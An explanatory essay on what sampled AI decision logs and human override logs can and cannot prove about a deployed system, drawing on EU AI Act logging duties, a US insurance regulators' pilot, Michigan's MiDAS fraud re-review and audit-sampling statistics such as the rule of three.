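# What sampled logs of AI decisions and human overrides can establish about a deployed system

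## Decision logs, override logs and the people who rely on them

An AI decision log records what an AI system decided, recommended or did while an organisation was using it. Many organisations also keep an override log, which records when a person rejected, changed or stopped what the system was doing. Auditors, regulators, courts and AI developers rely on both kinds of log to judge how a system behaves in daily use, which can differ a good deal from how it behaved in testing. A busy system produces far more records than anyone can read, so these groups usually take a sample and draw conclusions from it about the whole deployment. Those conclusions can be wrong for reasons that have little to do with the size of the sample.

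An invented benefits agency uses a model to recommend whether to grant or refuse applications. In one year the model makes 120,000 recommendations, and caseworkers override 2,400 of them, or 2%. A *decision record* stores one output of the model, along with the input, the model version, the time, and what the agency did with the output. An *override* is a person's recorded choice to reject, change or stop what the system decided or was doing. The *override log* records who made each override, when, and for what stated reason.

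### One application from start to finish

Suppose a woman applies to the agency for housing support. The agency's software sends the model her stated income, household size and payslips. The log normally records what the model received, but it often omits information that never reached the model, such as a second payslip that failed to upload or an explanation the form had no box for.

The model then recommends refusal. This step is usually the best documented, because the software that produces the recommendation can also record it, with a score, a model version and a time.

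Next the recommendation appears on a caseworker's screen, where the reasons may be shown beside it or only after a click. Many logs record nothing about this step. Someone reading the log a year later may be unable to tell what the caseworker saw, whether he opened the payslips, or whether he spent four seconds or twenty minutes on the case.

If he clicks to accept the refusal, the software records the time and his user name. If he grants the support, it opens an override record and prompts him for a reason. He can also respond in ways that the override log doesn't capture. For example, he might phone the applicant and ask her to resubmit with corrected figures, and the model would then produce a new recommendation.

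Finally, a letter goes out to the applicant, who may appeal and later win. The payment and the appeal are usually recorded in other databases, sometimes under a different case number. Unless someone links them to the decision record, that record still shows an accepted refusal and looks the same as the record of a correct one.

### What a useful record holds

Published lists of fields to log overlap a good deal. *ComplianceAtlas* (2026) describes a system that checks companies' documents against the EU's AI Act. It looks for a system identifier, a timestamp, a reference to the input, the output, an operator identifier and risk flags, and treats a log as deficient if nobody can link its entries to a version of the AI system. *Traccia* (2026) describes a logging platform that adds the reviewer's identity, the approval decision and any comments. Under a security standard from OWASP, a non-profit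 that publishes guidance on software security, the audit log for consequential actions by AI systems should capture who approved the action, when, with what parameters and with what result (quoted in *Agentic process evidence*, 2026).

For the benefits agency, a workable set would look something like this:

| Record | Field | What a reader cannot do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Case and decision identifiers | Join the decision to its override, payment or appeal |
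| Decision | Time and model version | Tell which model a finding concerns |
| Decision | Input as the model received it | Judge the decision afresh |
| Decision | Output, and what the screen showed | Know what the caseworker was responding to |
| Decision | Action taken and final outcome | Tell a refusal that stood from one that fell on appeal |
| Override | Link to the decision record | Find out what the person was overriding |
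| Override | Person and role | See whether overrides cluster around a few people |
| Override | Time | Check that the override came before the letter went out |
| Override | Original and replacement decision | Measure how much the person changed |
| Override | Stated reason | Separate a model error from a change in the applicant's circumstances |

The row for the original and replacement decision is easy to neglect because software often overwrites a draft with its final version. In Coverager's *The NAIC Is Building an AI Evaluation Playbook*, the chief executive of a company that sells letter-writing software to insurers recommends keeping the generated draft, the reviewer's changes and the final letter. He has a commercial interest, but the advice is sound because nobody can reconstruct what the reviewer did from the final letter alone.

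Logs from real systems can lack basic information. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) follows a company that installed Langfuse, an open-source tool for tracing calls to language models, partly to debug its product and partly to prepare for the AI Act. Its engineers could then trace what had happened in a given run, but the logs identified only the client organisation, not the person who checked the output. Recording individuals would have required changing how users log in and how the software records them, and might have conflicted with data privacy. A benefits agency with the same flaw could count its 2,400 overrides by office, but its logs would not show whether one caseworker had made half of them.

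### Population, frame, completeness and integrity

Four more terms matter as soon as anyone draws a sample. The *deployment population* is every decision the system made in the period the claim is about, logged or not. For the agency's year that means 120,000 decisions. The *sampling frame* is the list of records from which the reader actually draws. An auditor who asks for an export of the override log has a frame of 2,400 records, and no draw from it will ever include one of the 117,600 recommendations that caseworkers let stand. (The thing drawn is the *sampling unit*. Here it is one decision, but for an AI agent that carries out long tasks it might be a single call to an outside tool, a whole session, or a case that runs over several sessions.)

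A log is *complete* if it has a record of every decision in the deployment population. It has *integrity* if nobody has altered a record since it was written. A log can have either property without the other. For example, a log with 110,000 unaltered records of 120,000 decisions has integrity but is incomplete. The platform in *Traccia* stores a cryptographic hash of each input and output, a short code computed from the contents that changes if they are altered. The hashes help with integrity, but they can't reveal decisions that never reached the platform.

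Completeness is also hard to check because organisations tend to count their decisions by counting their records. If the agency's figure of 120,000 came from the log, it would include only logged decisions, and the total could be higher.

Reading a sample of a full log also differs from logging only a sample. A reader who finds something odd can go back to the full log for more records, but can't do so if the other decisions were never logged. *ComplianceAtlas* therefore counts sampling-only logging as a compliance gap.

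### Who reads the samples

Internal auditors, who work for the organisation that runs the system, typically test a control, which is a step staff are supposed to carry out every time, such as opening the applicant's file before accepting a refusal. They sample records and check each one for evidence of the step. Outside auditors do much the same for people who want an independent check. The lower the failure rate either group wants to rule out, the more records it needs.

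Regulators want to know whether an organisation is following the law and whether to investigate it further. Courts mostly start from one disputed decision. For the woman refused housing support, her own record matters more than any sample, although a sample becomes relevant if she alleges that the agency routinely refuses people with irregular incomes.

AI developers read samples of their own traffic to find failures and misuse and to decide what to fix. They have plenty of inputs and outputs, but often have no record of what the customer did with the outputs. The company that supplied the agency's model might hold all 120,000 recommendations but none of the 2,400 overrides.

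### What the EU AI Act requires, and from when

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, distinguishes *providers*, who develop a system or put it on the market, from *deployers*, who use it. Its rules on logging and oversight concern "high-risk" systems. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses, among them public authorities' assessments of who is eligible for benefits, so a European version of the invented agency would ordinarily be the deployer of a high-risk system. Four articles bear on its logs:

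- **Article 12** obliges providers to build high-risk systems so that they can record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The events should help people to identify risks and to monitor the system once it is in use.
- **Article 14** requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively while it is running. The overseer must be able to disregard, override or reverse an output.
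- **Article 19** requires providers to keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months.
- **Article 26** covers deployers. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, they must give the oversight job to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it, and must monitor the system's operation. They must also keep the automatic logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other law (data protection law in particular) provides otherwise.

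The six-month minimum is only half of the year the agency wants to make claims about. Also, none of the four articles expressly requires every high-risk system to log human overrides. The closest is Article 12(3), which requires logs to identify the people who verified a result, but it covers only remote biometric identification, such as face recognition at a distance. Overrides arguably fall under Article 12 anyway, because they are obviously relevant to monitoring. I think that is the better reading, but it is an inference from the text.

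None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). *Agentic process evidence* gives the new start dates from Article 113, as amended by Regulation (EU) 2026/1744: 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, which would include the agency's, and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI that falls under the EU product laws in Annex I.

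Guidance written before the summer of 2026 still gives the old date, but its practical observations hold up. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, by the consultant Sharma, draws on readiness assessments at about a dozen organisations. When asked for evidence of human oversight, teams tended to produce an organisational chart. Sharma wanted a named reviewer, that person's decision authority, the trigger for stepping in, and a record of what happened when the system went wrong. Most mid-sized companies had a policy on keeping records, but often could not show that it covered the AI system in question or that anyone knew how to retrieve the logs. One consultant's clients are too narrow a group to establish how common these gaps are, but an auditor can easily check for them before drawing any sample.

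### The interaction-trace gap

Even a log with every field filled in may miss important failures. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that current logging concentrates on system events (inputs, outputs, tool calls, model versions, errors), while many consequential failures arise between the person and the system. For instance, nobody may be sure who has the final say, or the person may misunderstand what the system has checked. The paper calls the missing information the "interaction-trace gap".

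Its remedy is a minimum logging schema with six kinds of entry:

- transfers of authority between person and system
- the system's declared role against the role it plays in practice
- the points at which oversight took place
- "repair episodes", in which one side corrects a misunderstanding
- "grounding signals", which indicate whether person and system are working from the same understanding
- who owned the final decision

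The entry on roles is the most likely to embarrass the benefits agency. Its model officially only advises caseworkers, but if they accept 98% of its recommendations, many within seconds, the model may in practice be deciding. A log of inputs and outputs alone would not show whether the model was advising or deciding.

The paper illustrates the schema with a synthetic hiring workflow and with *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a Canadian case in which an airline's chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about bereavement fares. The airline denied responsibility for the answer, but the tribunal held it liable. These examples make the gap plausible, but they do not measure how often the gap hides a failure or whether staff would fill in the extra entries honestly.

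There is also disagreement about what the law requires. The paper holds that for high-risk work shared between people and AI, ordinary logs are not enough to conform to Article 12. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) accepts that a bare log may satisfy part of the recording duty and relies on Article 14 instead. It argues that a record that cannot be used to settle the question at issue cannot serve as evidence that effective oversight of that decision was possible. This narrower position fits the wording better, since Article 12 refers to recording events and has no general list of what an entry must contain. The difference matters little to someone reading a sample. The agency could comply fully with the logging rule and still have records that leave open whether anybody was overseeing the model.

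### The US insurance regulators' pilot

American insurance regulators have instead begun by asking companies to describe their AI before asking for records. In the United States, insurance is regulated mainly by the states, which coordinate through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). In March 2026 twelve states, including California, Florida and Connecticut, began to pilot a common set of questions, first called the AI Systems Evaluation Tool and later the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement. Some states used it within examinations they had already planned and others used it as a free-standing questionnaire, according to the minutes of an August meeting (NAIC, 2026).

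The questions come in four exhibits, described in the law firm Foley's *What To Do If You Receive an NAIC AI Systems Evaluation Tool*. Exhibit A measures how much AI the insurer uses. Exhibit B covers governance, which insurers can describe in a narrative or a checklist. Exhibit C covers the details of high-risk systems, and Exhibit D covers the data behind them. After feedback from the pilot, NAIC added an explicit request for an inventory of models, according to the summary of changes to its *AI Risk Evaluation Supplement*. Insurers now report separately on models that directly affect consumers and on those with a material financial impact. Insurers who use the checklist must also cite the document and page behind each answer.

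As described, the exhibits concern systems, policies and data, and individual decisions would come up only if a regulator pressed further. In InsuranceNewsNet's *NAIC regulators debate the scope of AI guardrails* (2026), Pennsylvania's commissioner, Michael Humphreys, says his department starts with the scope of a company's AI use and may go deeper depending on the answers. PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance* reports that the things regulators are looking at include performance monitoring, change histories and whether a company can audit and explain an individual AI-generated outcome.

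The plan was for two rounds of public comment in the autumn, then a vote on version 7.0 at NAIC's national meeting in November 2026. The August minutes and the summary of changes both predate any vote, so they establish only what was planned. Individual states have meanwhile acted on their own. In early December Connecticut proposed ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims, and a requirement that insurers have mechanisms to halt unauthorised AI actions (Rodriguez, 2026, *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims*). Every use of such a mechanism would be an override and would belong in the override log.

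At the August meeting, Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, a credit rating agency for insurers, said a company should be able to demonstrate human oversight with an example in which a person challenged a result, changed it or stopped the process. He also told the regulators, according to the NAIC minutes, that the most consistent answer he hears to questions about governance is that a human is in the loop, and that he mostly hears this in conversation, with little documentation. Requiring an example would improve on that, but the benefits agency could meet the requirement with one well-documented case out of its 2,400 overrides, and so could an agency whose caseworkers had overridden the model only once all year.

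## Claims a sample can support and the premises behind them

One well-documented override is good evidence that a caseworker once overruled the model. People often use similar records to support much larger claims. The table lists eight claims, roughly from weakest to strongest, with examples from the invented benefits agency.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Meets the need | Only seems to |
|---|---|---|---|
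| This event happened | One authentic record | A log entry from 3 March in which a named caseworker turns a refusal into a grant | A manager's assurance that caseworkers do this all the time |
| This case can be reconstructed | Linked records of input, output, model version, review and outcome | An outsider can follow one application from payslip to letter | The file holds the letter and a description of the current model |
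| The rate is about *x* | A random sample from a complete list, judged afresh | Re-review finds 50 errors in 1,000 random decisions, so about 5% are wrong | Caseworkers overrode 2% of recommendations, so about 2% were wrong |
| The rate is below *x* | The same, with a limit fixed beforehand and enough records to rule out anything higher | 300 random decisions without an error, for a limit of 1% | 30 random decisions without an error, for the same limit |
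| It never happened | A reliable test of every decision in a complete log | A search of all 120,000 records, checked against the count of letters posted, finds no refusal sent before a caseworker approved it | 300 random records contain no such refusal |
| Group A is treated differently from group B | Group membership, enough decisions from each group, and comparable cases | Among applicants in similar circumstances, re-review finds twice as many wrongful refusals in group A | The agency refuses more people in group A |
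| The control worked all year | Evidence of the step from every part of the year | Weekly random draws show that caseworkers opened the file before accepting a refusal | A December sample shows the same |
| Human oversight prevents harm | A comparison with what would have happened without it | Chance decides which recommendations a caseworker checks, and fewer eligible people in the checked group are left without support | Caseworkers made 2,400 overrides |

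A single record can prove that an event happened and so refute the claim that it never did. But no sample can prove that an event never happened, since it might be in a record outside the sample.

American unemployment insurance has a good working model for supporting claims about a rate. In a programme called Benefit Accuracy Measurement, states draw random samples of paid and denied benefit claims every week and independent state investigators audit them, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Benefit Accuracy Measurement Program Information Collection Renewal* (2026). The department's *1205-0245 Supporting Statement Part B* explains that investigators go beyond the file and contact claimants, employers and others to check the facts.

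The U.S. Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Program Letter No. 01-26* (2025) comes with a specimen report for a fictional "State ZZ", which is a useful guide to wording such results. Among people denied benefits because of their earnings record, the estimated rate of wrongful denial is 11.55%, plus or minus 5.95 percentage points. According to a footnote, the state drew no sample in four of the weeks, so the estimate doesn't cover the whole population. For denials based on how the person's last job ended, the estimated rate is 0.76%, plus or minus 1.48 points. The true rate could therefore be 2%, so the sample doesn't support a claim that it is below 1%.

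Comparing groups requires information that a decision log may not contain. From 2012 to 2023, DUO, the Dutch student finance agency, used a risk-profiling algorithm to help choose which students to investigate for wrongly claiming the grant for living away from home. After people raised concerns about bias against students with a non-European migration background, DUO asked the national statistics office for data on students' origins, as *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) describes. The office supplied totals, which can show that an agency investigated one group more often, but not whether two students in the same circumstances fared differently.

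Correct decisions in a sample do not show that a control works, because the model may have been right without any help from the caseworkers. A claim that human oversight is effective requires more evidence. According to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework from a research seminar on the subject, effective oversight depends on whether errors are detectable, whether the overseer can identify them, and whether the available interventions work. The framework also covers the risks that people introduce when they intervene. Some of the agency's 2,400 overrides may have turned a correct grant into a wrongful refusal, and a count of overrides would not distinguish these from the good ones.

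### From a clean sample to a sound system

Suppose an auditor draws 300 of the agency's decision records, finds nothing wrong with any of them, and concludes that the system made sound decisions all year. Her argument needs seven premises, and any of them can be false while the sample stays clean:

1. *The frame holds every decision.* Suppose 6,000 applications go through an overnight service that writes to a different server, and a third of those decisions are wrong. The auditor could draw from the other 114,000 records for years without meeting one of the 2,000 errors.
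2. *Chance picked the sample, and it is large enough.* A team leader who picks the files himself may pick the tidy ones. Size matters too. If the system errs 5% of the time and the auditor draws only 30 records, she has about a one-in-five chance of seeing no errors at all.
3. *The system did not change.* The supplier replaces the model on 1 November, but the auditor's records stop at the end of October. They describe a model that the agency no longer uses.
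4. *Staff wrote the records at the time and left them alone.* In the week before the audit, one office fills in a year's worth of blank "file opened" boxes. Every record in the sample then has evidence of a check that may never have taken place.
5. *The auditor counted the exceptions.* Twenty of the 300 files won't open, so she draws twenty replacements. If the appeals team had locked those files because the applicants were contesting them, she has swapped the likeliest errors for ordinary cases.
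6. *An override means disagreement, and no override means agreement.* The auditor treats a recommendation as correct if a caseworker accepted it. But an override requires a written reason and an acceptance requires one click, so caseworkers with a backlog accept nearly everything.
7. *The reader would recognise an error.* The woman who applied for housing support had a second payslip that failed to upload. On the record that remains, her refusal looks right.

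Real data support some of these worries. In the year to June 2023, according to the U.S. Department of Labor, the unemployment investigators found errors in 13.95% of paid claims where the claimant answered their questionnaire and 25.04% where the claimant did not. The overall rate works out to 16.1%, but the investigators would have reported 13.95% if they had dropped the nonrespondents. (The department's table gives the overall rate as 38.99%, which is the sum of the two percentages.)

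*Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System* (Charette) reports that when the US veterans' agency automated its disability ratings, the software significantly overestimated benefits compared with what a human rater would have approved. Yet staff overrode only 2% of 1.4 million ratings.

Readers may also fail to spot errors. In the user studies reported in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people checking the recorded steps of AI agents missed small but consequential errors. A redesigned display made them faster and more confident, but not meaningfully more accurate.

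Reading more records fixes only one of these faults, a sample that is too small. If the overnight decisions are missing from the frame, 3,000 clean records are as misleading as 300. Even if all seven premises hold, the auditor can't conclude that the system makes no mistakes. From 300 clean records, the auditor can rule out an error rate above about 1% with 95% confidence, but in an agency this size the system could still have made nearly 1,200 wrong decisions.

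Organisations also mistake the sample for a safeguard. In *Why Human Audits of AI Decisions Fail*, published by Insurance Thought Leadership, Matthew Arthurs imagines an insurer whose weekly output rises from 1,000 decisions to 5,000 while its review team stays about the same size. The share that people review falls from 10% to perhaps 5%. Arthurs objects that the insurer is confusing a sample of decisions with a system for governing them. He is right about protecting customers, because the number of unreviewed decisions rises from 900 to 4,750. But the sample is now a better measurement, because the insurer reviews 250 decisions a week instead of 100, and precision depends much more on that number than on the percentage.

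### Proof drills

At the other extreme, technology manager Kostakis Bouzoukas's *Effective AI Oversight Through Proof Drills* (The Regulatory Review, March 2026) proposes examining one case at a time. Firms would regularly practise reconstructing a single recent decision that AI influenced, and regulators would ask them to do it during examinations. The firm would have a limited time to produce a packet of timestamped records that an outsider can follow from start to finish. Bouzoukas offers 72 hours as a starting point for some kinds of work.

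Besides the usual records of the decision and its review, the packet should include the model's instructions and settings at the time, the sources of the main information behind the outcome, and monitoring data for the period. It should also record who was responsible, who approved important changes to the system, and the reasons for any later changes.

If a firm can't produce the packet, Bouzoukas treats that as a sign of a gap the firm should fix before a second test, not as proof of wrongdoing.

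This test takes little effort, and a single failure refutes a firm's claim that it can reconstruct any decision on demand. A success is much weaker evidence for that claim. If the benefits agency could reconstruct only half its cases, it would still pass half of all drills on randomly chosen cases. Even passing twelve monthly drills in a row would be compatible with about 22% of cases being impossible to reconstruct.

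Those figures also assume that the case is picked at random, and the proposal has no rule for picking it. A firm that chooses its own case will naturally choose one with good records, so the regulator should draw the case from a list of all decisions. It should sometimes draw an old case, because a recent one can't show whether last year's records survive.

A drill also tests only the records of a decision. The agency might perfectly reconstruct the refusal of housing support, including the four seconds the caseworker spent on it, but that wouldn't make the refusal any less wrong. Bouzoukas claims only that drills show whether a review can rest on records instead of assurances. That claim is reasonable for a sample of one, as long as nobody extends it to cases the firm didn't have to produce.

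### Michigan's re-review of MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency eventually re-examined tens of thousands of its decisions. Between October 2013 and August 2015, it used software called MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, to accuse people of benefit fraud. MiDAS followed fixed rules, or "logic trees", and was not AI in the modern sense. The *Opinion and Order Denying Motions* in *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2020), from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, describes how it worked. When the software found a mismatch between an employer's wage records and a person's claim, it sent the person a questionnaire. Anyone who didn't reply within 10 days online, or 14 by post, was found to have deliberately misled the agency. The agency then demanded the money back with a penalty of two to four times the amount, and could take it from tax refunds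 and wages.

The first widely quoted error rate came from appealed cases. By September 2015, staff had re-reviewed 7,328 cases that the agency had pulled out of the queue for appeal hearings, and had upheld only 582 (8%) (FOX 17's *Thousands of unemployment cases reviewed; 8% affirmed as fraud* (2015)). People with a good defence are more likely to appeal, and the agency said it had received new information on a number of these cases. The success rate among appeals is therefore a poor guide to the error rate among all accusations. Yet Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reported that MiDAS had "a 92% error rate" on the ground that only 8% of appeals had affirmed fraud.

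By December 2016, the agency had re-reviewed a larger batch of 22,427 cases and found no fraud in 20,965 of them, or 93%, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017). Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) noted that these were only some of the 53,633 cases the system had flagged. The batch consisted of cases that the computer had decided alone and was not a random sample. Gilman's later article in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology* says, without these qualifications, that MiDAS accused more than 40,000 people and that 93% of the accusations were wrong.

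The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency published the full results in August 2017, in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). It had re-reviewed all 62,784 cases in which it had penalised someone who did not appeal. It reversed 85% of the 40,195 findings the computer had made alone, and 44% of the 22,589 that had gone to an investigator. The total was 43,928 reversals, or 70% (MIRS News Service's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* (2017)). Applying the earlier 93% to every case would have given about 58,400 reversals.

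The early batch was unrepresentative even of the computer's decisions. If all 22,427 cases in it were among the 40,195, the agency must have reversed only about 74% of the rest. The population is also uncertain. Adding the 4,955 cases that people had settled through appeals brings the August total to 67,739, about 14,000 more than the number reported in the news eight months earlier. The agency did not explain the difference in its announcement.

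The system's record is still poor. The agency began refunding more than $20.8 million, and in January 2024 a court gave final approval to a further $20 million settlement (Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024)).

### Why 85% and 44% do not measure human review

The agency re-read every unappealed case, so sampling error can't explain the gap between the 85% and 44% error rates. We still can't conclude that human review lowered the error rate, because two very different histories would produce the same figures.

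In the first history, only 44% of the accusations investigators received were wrong, and they confirmed every one, so human review prevented no wrongful findings. In the second, the accusations they received were wrong as often as all the others, with 850 wrong in every 1,000, and they cleared 732 of those 850 people and nobody else. That would leave 268 findings of fraud, 118 of them (again 44%) wrong, but the investigators would have prevented 86% of the wrongful findings. The re-review can't distinguish the two histories because it covered only people the agency had penalised, not those an investigator had cleared.

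The two groups differed in more than human review. Cases with staff involvement also included contact with the claimant, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017). Some of the benefit, if there was any, may have come from reaching claimants who had never seen the questionnaire rather than from an investigator's judgement.

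It is also unclear which decisions people made. Staff could make fraud findings themselves, but they used the same logic trees as the software, so a record with an employee's name on it may only show that someone applied the software's rules by hand. The system also showed that a person had been involved only if that person edited the file. An agency witness testified that an examiner had decided the case of Kristen Mendyk, one of the plaintiffs, but the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan pointed out that the changes that closed her case were marked "batch", which meant an automatic step. Those changes happened within seconds of each other, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m. In Michelle Davison's case, all but one of the relevant entries had employees' names beside them, and she still won her appeal.

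A reversal also doesn't always mean that a careful reviewer would have caught the mistake. Partway through re-reviewing the cases that had involved staff, the agency had reversed 6,872 out of 14,454 and published its reasons (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017)). In 72% of the reversals, it had spread a person's quarterly wages evenly across the weeks, a practice that the federal government later disallowed. It now reversed such cases unless the employer supplied weekly figures, which employers often failed to do. In another 15%, the agency had reached the claimant and learned something new. An investigator who followed the agency's rules and used the information then on file could have made many of these findings without noticing anything wrong. The findings were still unfair to the people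 accused, but the reversal rate includes errors caused by bad rules and missing facts as well as errors of judgement.

Michigan would have had to send its investigators cases at random and track the people they cleared to find out what the investigators contributed. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) describes a method for organisations that can't let software decide alone. A person makes the final decision in every case, and chance determines which cases come with an AI recommendation. Random assignment avoids what researchers call the selective labels problem, where the decisions themselves determine which outcomes anyone can observe. The benefits agency could hide the model's recommendation from caseworkers in a random share of applications and compare the results to see whether the recommendations help the caseworkers. No group in this design gets a decision from the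 model alone, but the paper derives limits on how well the model would have done, so the agency could also estimate a range for how much its caseworkers add.

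## Drawing the sample and calculating what it rules out

An auditor who wants to estimate how often the agency's system goes wrong should select the records she reads at random. This prevents favouritism, and if she knows how likely each record was to be selected, she can calculate how far the sample might plausibly differ from the whole log. She can't do that calculation without knowing those probabilities, however many records she reads.

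Under IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 530 Audit Sampling* (2022), the Irish edition of the international standard ISA 530, sampling is statistical only if the auditor selects items at random and uses probability theory to evaluate the results. The common ways of choosing records compare as follows:

| Selection | What it looks like at the agency | Can the auditor calculate the sampling error? |
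|---|---|---|
| Random | Software draws 300 of the 120,000 record numbers | Yes |
| Systematic | Every 400th record after a random start | Yes, unless the order of the list has a matching pattern |
| Stratified | Separate random draws from overridden and accepted decisions | Yes, after weighting each group by its size |
| Haphazard | The auditor scrolls through the log and clicks on records without a plan | No |
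| Block | Every record from one week in March | No |
| Hand-picked | A team leader chooses the files | No |

Systematic selection is convenient, but it can produce a biased sample if the log has a repeating pattern. Suppose the agency's software processes applications in batches of 400 and sorts each batch by income. Every 400th record then comes from the same place in its batch, and the auditor may read 300 applications from people with almost no income. Block selection fails because neighbouring records tend to resemble each other and to differ from records elsewhere in the log.

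Haphazard selection feels random to the person doing it, and some experts used to recommend taking up to twice as many items to make up for any bias. *The effectiveness of increasing sample size* (Hall, Herron and colleagues, 2001) tested this advice on 142 people who picked samples from two populations. They picked some items too often, and taking more items made no significant difference in one population and only a minor one in the other. According to the researchers' summary, *Research Summary 22* (Journal of Accountancy, 2001), the participants were accounting students choosing from simulated inventory bins and vouchers, and the size and location of the items influenced their picks. A decision log is a list, and the researchers suspected that people choosing from lists have similar biases, but they hadn't tested this.

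Haphazard selection was common in auditing a decade ago and may still be. *Insights into Large Audit Firm Sampling Policies* (Christensen, Elder and Glover, 2015) reports that five of the six large audit firms surveyed allowed it when testing controls, and only one of those five required a larger sample when it was used. There is little excuse for it with a decision log, since a computer can draw 300 random record numbers in a moment.

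Hand-picked records are fine for learning how the agency works. *AS 2315*, the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board's sampling standard for auditors of listed companies, excludes this kind of reading from its guidance. Hand-picked records become a problem only when someone uses them to estimate a percentage.

Even a random draw is worthless as evidence if somebody can repeat it until the result looks good. If 5% of the agency's decisions are wrong, a random sample of 60 has only about a 5% chance of containing no errors, but someone who draws twenty such samples has a 61% chance of getting at least one without errors to show the auditor. *SignalCount* (Agius-D'Arrigo, Ju and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to prevent this in a system that estimates how many records in a database meet some criterion. The software computes a scrambled code from each record's identifier and a starting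 value called a seed, then keeps the 1,000 records with the lowest codes. The seed depends only on the query, so repeating the query returns the same sample. The benefits auditor could choose a seed after the agency has handed over its list, and anyone could later check her draw.

### Sampling risk and the tolerable rate

Both standards concern financial accounts, but their terms are useful for decision logs. *Sampling risk* is the risk that the auditor's conclusion from the sample differs from the one she would have reached by applying the same test to every record. *Non-sampling risk* is the risk of a wrong conclusion for any other reason, such as an unsuitable test or a failure to recognise an error. The PCAOB points out that an auditor can test every transaction and still miss a misstatement (this wording applies until an amendment takes effect on 15 December 2026).

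Statistics can quantify only sampling risk, so the calculations below test only one of the seven premises needed to infer from a clean sample that the system is sound.

A *deviation* is a sampled record that fails the auditor's test, for example because the caseworker never opened the file before accepting a refusal. The *tolerable rate* is the highest deviation rate the auditor would accept. The PCAOB suggests that 5% or less may be reasonable if she wants high assurance from the sample alone, and 10% or more if she also has other evidence. She should fix the rate before reading any records, because otherwise she could pick whatever limit the sample happens to meet.

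In the standard's example, the tolerable rate is 5% and the sample size is 60. If the auditor finds no deviations, she may conclude that the risk of a true rate above 5% is acceptably low, but if she finds two or more, she may conclude that it is unacceptably high. The reason is that if the true rate were exactly 5%, about 4.6% of random samples of 60 would contain no deviations, whereas 42% would contain two or fewer.

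The example doesn't cover a sample with one deviation, which an auditor who wants 95% confidence also can't accept. One in 60 is only 1.7%, but if the true rate were at the 5% limit, 19% of samples would contain one deviation or none.

Audit firms use samples of this size or smaller. Christensen and colleagues calculated sample sizes of between 22 and 59 for tests of controls from the firms' answers. An auditor who finds no deviations needs a sample of 59 to conclude with 95% confidence that the deviation rate is below 5%, and a sample of 22 to conclude with 90% confidence that it is below 10%.

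These numbers suit company accounts better than benefit decisions. A financial auditor usually has other tests as well, and a payment without evidence of approval may still be proper. A tolerable rate of 5% might also be reasonable for checking whether the agency's caseworkers opened the file. But if the deviation is a wrong decision, the same rate means tolerating 6,000 wrong decisions a year.

### What a clean sample rules out

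Suppose the auditor reads *n* random records and finds no errors. If a share *p* of all decisions is wrong, each record has a chance of 1 − *p* of being correct, and the chance that all *n* are correct is (1 − *p*)^*n*. As *p* rises, a clean sample becomes less and less likely. The 95% *upper bound* is the value of *p* at which the chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

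Carter and Woolson (2004) derive this formula for small medical trials in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, and also use it in reverse to choose a sample size. Their example is a cancer drug that causes irreversible hearing loss in up to 31% of patients. If seven patients take the drug together with a protective treatment and none loses hearing, researchers can conclude with 90% confidence only that the rate under the treatment is below 31%.

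There is a shortcut for samples of more than about 30. Taking logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, and ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the upper bound is roughly 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. For the agency's 120,000 decisions, the exact formula gives these results:

| Random records, all clean | 95% upper bound on the error rate | Wrong decisions that could remain |
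|---|---|---|
| 22 | 12.7% | 15,300 |
| 60 | 4.9% | 5,800 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1,200 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 120 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 12 |

The bound is the worst case that the sample hasn't excluded, not an estimate. The agency may well have made far fewer than 5,800 wrong decisions, but 60 records without an error aren't enough to establish that. "95% confidence" means that if the true rate were above the bound, fewer than one random sample in twenty would contain no wrong decisions. It doesn't mean that the true rate has a 95% probability of being below the bound, because that probability also depends on what the auditor already knew about the system.

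*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same formula to red-team evaluations, in which testers try to provoke an AI model into producing something harmful. Testers need 299 trials with no harmful output to rule out a harm rate of 1 in 100, 2,995 for 1 in 1,000 and 29,956 for 1 in 10,000. Some popular sets of test prompts are much too small to rule out the lower rates. With 520 prompts, a model that fails once in every 1,000 trials still has a 59% chance of a perfect score.

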